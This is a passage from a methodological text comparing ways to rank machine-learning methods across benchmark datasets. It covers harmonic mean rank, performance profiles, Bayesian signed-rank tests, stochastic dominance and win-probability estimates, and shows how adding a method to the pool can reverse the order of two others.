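Adding a method can reverse the order of two others by harmonic mean rank even when the gap between their average ranks stays the same. Suppose that A comes first on one dataset and sixth on another, and B comes second on both. Their harmonic mean ranks are 1.71 and 2, so A leads. A new method that wins on both datasets moves A to second and seventh place and B to third on both. The harmonic mean ranks become 3.11 and 3, so B leads. The gap between their average ranks stays at 1.5 because both methods move down one place on each dataset.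 The order by harmonic mean rank changes because a drop from first to second place raises that mean far more than a drop from sixth to seventh.

The next table applies all of these summaries to the two-dataset example, first with A, B and C alone, then with the two weak baselines, and then with the specialist instead of the baselines:

| Summary | A, B, C | With two weak baselines | With specialist D |
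|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 0.20, 0.21, 0.25 | unchanged | unchanged |
| Average rank | 2, 2, 2 | unchanged | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Normalised score | 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.65, 0.50 | 0.19, 0.33, 0.50 |
| Improvability | 16.7%, 29.5%, 33.3% | unchanged | 56.7%, 49.5%, 46.7% |
| Harmonic mean rank | 1.5, 2.0, 1.5 | unchanged | 2.4, 2.4, 1.6 |

The specialist completely reverses the order by improvability, from A, B, C to C, B, A.

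In real tables these summaries also differ from average rank for reasons that have little to do with the pool. On 18 of the 51 datasets in *TabArena*, the tuned and ensembled version of TabPFNv2 has no score of its own and is given a default random forest's. On the rest it has 11 outright wins, the most of any entry. It comes 11th by Elo and average rank, joint sixth by improvability, third by normalised score and first by harmonic mean rank. Clipping explains much of the third place, since the normalised score gives a default random forest 0, the same as the median. TabDPT, with seven wins, rises from 21st by Elo to fourth by harmonic mean rank. The mean and the rescaled summaries can't be used to tell which of two methods would win more often in a direct comparison, and only the mean would keep the two in the same order if the pool changed.

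### Performance profiles

Developers of optimisation software faced the same problem with running times, where a few hard problems can dominate an average. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, proposed plotting a curve for each program, which they call a solver, instead of computing one number. They divide the time $t_{p,s}$ that solver *s* needs on problem *p* by the time of the fastest solver on that problem, and then count the share of the $n_p$ problems on which this ratio is at most τ:

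$$\rho_s(\tau) = \frac{1}{n_p}\left|\left\{p : \frac{t_{p,s}}{\min_{s'} t_{p,s'}} \leq \tau\right\}\right|$$

At τ = 1 the curve gives the share of problems on which the solver is fastest, and for large τ the share that it solves at all. A solver that fails on a problem gets the largest ratio allowed, so the problem can stay in the comparison. Dropping it would penalise the solvers that did not fail. In one comparison, the curves show that the solver LOQO was fastest on about 61% of problems, and that SNOPT had fewer wins but solved more than 90% of the problems within 40 times the fastest time. One problem can shift a curve by at most $1/n_p$, where $n_p$ is the number of problems, much as one dataset has limited influence on an average rank.

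The fastest time comes from the pool. Nicholas Gould and Jennifer Scott showed in 2016 that removing the best solver can reverse the order of the others. Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018), in *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, reproduce their invented running times for three solvers on five problems:

| Running time on problem | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
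| Solver A | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Solver B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Solver C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Fastest time with A in the pool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fastest time without A | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

With all three solvers in the pool, C is within twice the fastest time on three of the five problems (a share of 0.6) and B on two (0.4), so C looks better at τ = 2. Solver A is the fastest on problems 2 to 5, so removing it raises the fastest time on each of these. B is then within twice the fastest time on all five problems (1.0), and C is still within it on three (0.6).

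The order by average rank does not reverse here: B is ahead of C both with A in the pool (2.2 against 2.4) and without it (1.4 against 1.6). Performance profiles and average ranks are sensitive to different additions to the pool. Adding a solver that is never the fastest, such as a weakened copy of another, changes no other solver's profile, but it can easily change the order by average rank.

Gould and Scott suggested repeatedly removing the best solver and redrawing the profiles, which becomes laborious with many solvers. Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam average the successive profiles into one curve. On these running times, B's averaged curve is ahead of C's at τ = 2, by 0.7 to 0.6. At τ = 1 both are at 0.3, although B is faster than C on three of the five problems. The averaged curve still uses the fastest times in the initial pool, so it depends less on the choice of solvers but is not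 independent of it.

### Comparing two methods without the rest

The Bayesian signed-rank test, which Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and others proposed in place of Wilcoxon's test, estimates how probable it is that one method is better than another by a margin that matters. Someone first chooses a margin *r*, such as one percentage point of accuracy, below which a difference is negligible in practice. The test takes the differences $z_1, \dots, z_N$ between the two methods' scores, adds an artificial observation $z_0$ that represents the prior, and draws random weights $\omega_i$ that sum to one. It then adds up the weights of all pairs of datasets whose average difference exceeds the margin:

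$$\theta_{A} = \sum_{i=0}^{N}\sum_{j=0}^{N} \omega_i \omega_j\, \mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{z_i + z_j}{2} > r\right]$$

A second sum covers the pairs that favour B by more than the margin, and a third covers the pairs that fall within it. The program computes all three sums for many random draws of the weights, and the probability that A is better is the share of draws in which A's sum is the largest. Wilcoxon's statistic also amounts to a count of pairs with a positive average difference, but with equal weights and no margin.

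Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compare ROCKET and InceptionTime on their 108 datasets. The Bayesian test gives a 77.7% probability that ROCKET is better, 17.3% that there is no meaningful difference, and 5% that InceptionTime is better. This makes it rather improbable that the two are equivalent, even though the Wilcoxon test finds no significant difference between them (p = 0.15).

The test uses only the two methods' scores, so the other methods in the pool don't affect the result. It assumes that score differences are on a common scale across datasets, because it averages differences from pairs of datasets and compares each average with a single margin. It compares methods only in pairs, and the results may not combine into a consistent overall order. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues suggest that its probabilities could replace the p-values in their matrix, which orders the methods by another rule.

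#### Generalised stochastic dominance

Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, start from the fact that people value scores differently. One user might care mostly about avoiding accuracies below 0.7, and another about every extra point above 0.95. A *utility function u* expresses such a preference by giving each possible score a value between 0 and 1. Method A dominates method B if A has at least as high an average utility under every admissible function:

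$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i u(s_{iA}) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i u(s_{iB}) \quad \text{for all admissible } u$$

A function is admissible if better scores get higher values and, where the measure allows it, larger gaps between scores get larger gaps in value. If one admissible function favours A and another favours B, the two are left unordered. The definition also covers several measures at once, such as accuracy and AUC, in which case one combination of scores counts as better only if it is at least as good on every measure.

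With a single measure, dominance falls between two familiar comparisons. If only the order of the scores matters, A dominates B when, for every threshold, A reaches it on at least as many datasets as B does. If the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter fully, the admissible functions are essentially straight lines, and dominance reduces to comparing mean scores.

In one of their examples, method A has accuracies of 0.8 on three datasets and 0.6 on two, while method B has 0.6 on the first three and 0.8 on the other two. A has the better average rank, 1.4 to 1.6. Adding method C, with 0.9 on the first three datasets and 0.7 on the last two, reverses the order of A and B, because C falls between them only on the datasets where B wins. Their average ranks become 2.4 and 2.2. Dominance still places A above B. A scores 0.8 on three datasets and B does so on two, so any utility function that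 prefers 0.8 to 0.6 gives A the higher expected utility, whatever other methods are compared. The relation therefore satisfies IIA.

This requires scores to be comparable across datasets, which Jansen and colleagues think is unavoidable. They argue that someone who refuses to compare a score either with scores on other datasets or with other methods' scores on the same dataset has nothing left to compare it with. They overlook the option of comparing just two methods at a time on each dataset, as pairwise majority does, which satisfies IIA but risks cycles. They also suspect that relative measures such as Webb's ratio violate IIA much as ranks do. That is true of an ordinary average of ratios to the pool's best score, but not of Webb's geometric mean, because the reference score cancels when two methods are compared.

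The check for dominance finds the admissible utility function least favourable to A. A dominates if it does at least as well as the other method under that function. The search is a linear program, which can be solved quickly, although the number of constraints can grow with the fourth power of the number of distinct scores. A parameter δ sets the smallest difference in value that a utility function must give to two different scores. Raising δ excludes extreme functions, so more pairs of methods can be ordered.

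Jansen and colleagues tried this with eight classifiers on 16 UCI datasets, using accuracy, AUC and the Brier score, which measures the error of predicted probabilities. Gradient-boosted trees dominated all the others even with δ at zero. Random forest and boosted decision stumps came next, with no order between them. At the largest δ the data allowed, two pairs remained unordered, including random forest and the stumps. When the group used only the order of the scores and ignored the sizes of the gaps, only two of the 28 pairs had an order, so most of the ordering depended on the assumption that gaps are comparable.

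The pool can still have a mild effect in practice. The linear program uses the finite set of scores in the table, so adding a method adds scores, which put new constraints on the utility functions. With fewer admissible functions, the program may be able to order a pair that had no order before. It cannot reverse an existing order, because a method that wins under every function in a set also wins under every function in a smaller subset. Significance tests on all pairs still depend on the pool through the correction for multiple tests.

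### Estimating the chance of winning

To estimate the probability that a method will come first on a new dataset, Painsky starts from its share of past wins and adds weighted counts of the lower places:

$$\hat{p}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l} w_l\, c_{jl}$$

Here $c_{jl}$ is the number of datasets on which method *j* finished in position *l*. The weights are non-negative, sum to one and do not increase down the ranking. Putting all the weight on first place gives the share of wins. He offers two ways to choose the weights. A cautious formula, for the first two places only, gives first place the weight 1 − 1/(2*N* + 2), or 0.967 for 14 datasets. The more flexible way leaves out one dataset at a time and picks the weights that best predict its winner from the other datasets, usually using only the top three places.

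On 36 hard tabular datasets, CatBoost and XGBoost had equal shares of wins, about 27% each, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost five times. Painsky's estimate separates them, with 27.8% for XGBoost and 24.5% for CatBoost. He then tested the estimates on datasets that he had held back, using the logarithmic loss, which is lower when the estimate gave the actual winner a higher probability:

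| Study | Methods | Loss, share of wins | Loss, Painsky's estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hard tabular datasets | 19 | 1.86 | 1.78 | 0.0075 |
| Fernández-Delgado and colleagues, Weka versions | 51 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 0.07 |
| 111 tabular datasets | 20 | 2.45 | 2.42 | 0.01 |

The gains are consistent but small. Giving all 51 Weka classifiers the same probability would produce a loss of 3.93, so the share of wins improves on that by nearly as much as his estimate does.

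Painsky also reports larger losses for the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry model, but that comparison is doubtful. He lists different leading methods for average rank, Borda count and Bradley–Terry on the same two studies, which cannot happen with complete rankings. He had only the top three places for the 36 hard datasets. Incomplete data or a different treatment of ties may explain the other disagreements. In any case, the losses are weak evidence about average ranks computed from a full table.

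A probability of winning is defined relative to a set of competitors, so it should depend on the pool to some extent. The probability that a method comes first must fall when a strong rival joins. But adding a method can also reverse the order of two others. In the ten-dataset example, when the pool contains only A and B, A leads for any weights that favour first place over second. After the weakened copy of B joins, the weights 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19 that Painsky found for the Weka classifiers give A 0.364, from six first places and four third places, and B 0.390, from four first places and six second places. The copy never won a dataset, but it took A's second places. With all the weight on first place, A would keep its lead by 0.6 to 0.4.

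Painsky advises leaving out methods that are not serious contenders, because they add noise. For the Weka analysis he also kept only one version of each algorithm. Either step would remove the weakened copy here. Both also make the result depend on someone's judgement of which methods are contenders. That is reasonable if the person decides before seeing the scores.

### The summaries side by side

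The third column of the table shows which additions to the pool can reverse the order of two existing methods when the datasets and scores stay the same.

| Summary | Main assumption | Additions that can reverse two methods | Always gives a full order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, mean win rate | Every step in rank counts equally | A method that lands between them on some dataset | Yes |
| Elo rating, complete table | One strength per method explains all results | The same as for average rank | Yes, if the ratings are finite |
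| Mean score | Equal gaps mean the same on every dataset | None | Yes |
| Geometric mean of errors | Equal ratios mean the same on every dataset | None | Yes, if no error is zero |
| Normalised score | The distance from median to best is a fair unit | Any method that moves the median or the best, even one that always loses | Yes |
| Improvability | The best error in the pool is the right target | Only a new best on some dataset | Yes |
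| Harmonic mean rank | High places count far more than low ones | Any method that beats at least one of them on some dataset | Yes |
| Performance profile | Ratios to the fastest solver are comparable | Only a new fastest solver on some problem | No, the curves can cross |
| Multiple Comparison Matrix | As for the mean score | None | Yes, by mean score |
| Bayesian signed-rank test | Differences are comparable, and the margin is sensible | None | No, it covers one pair at a time |
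| Generalised stochastic dominance | Scores are comparable across datasets | None, though an addition can settle an unordered pair | No |
| Painsky's win probability | Future datasets resemble past ones | Any method that takes one of the places that carry weight | Yes |
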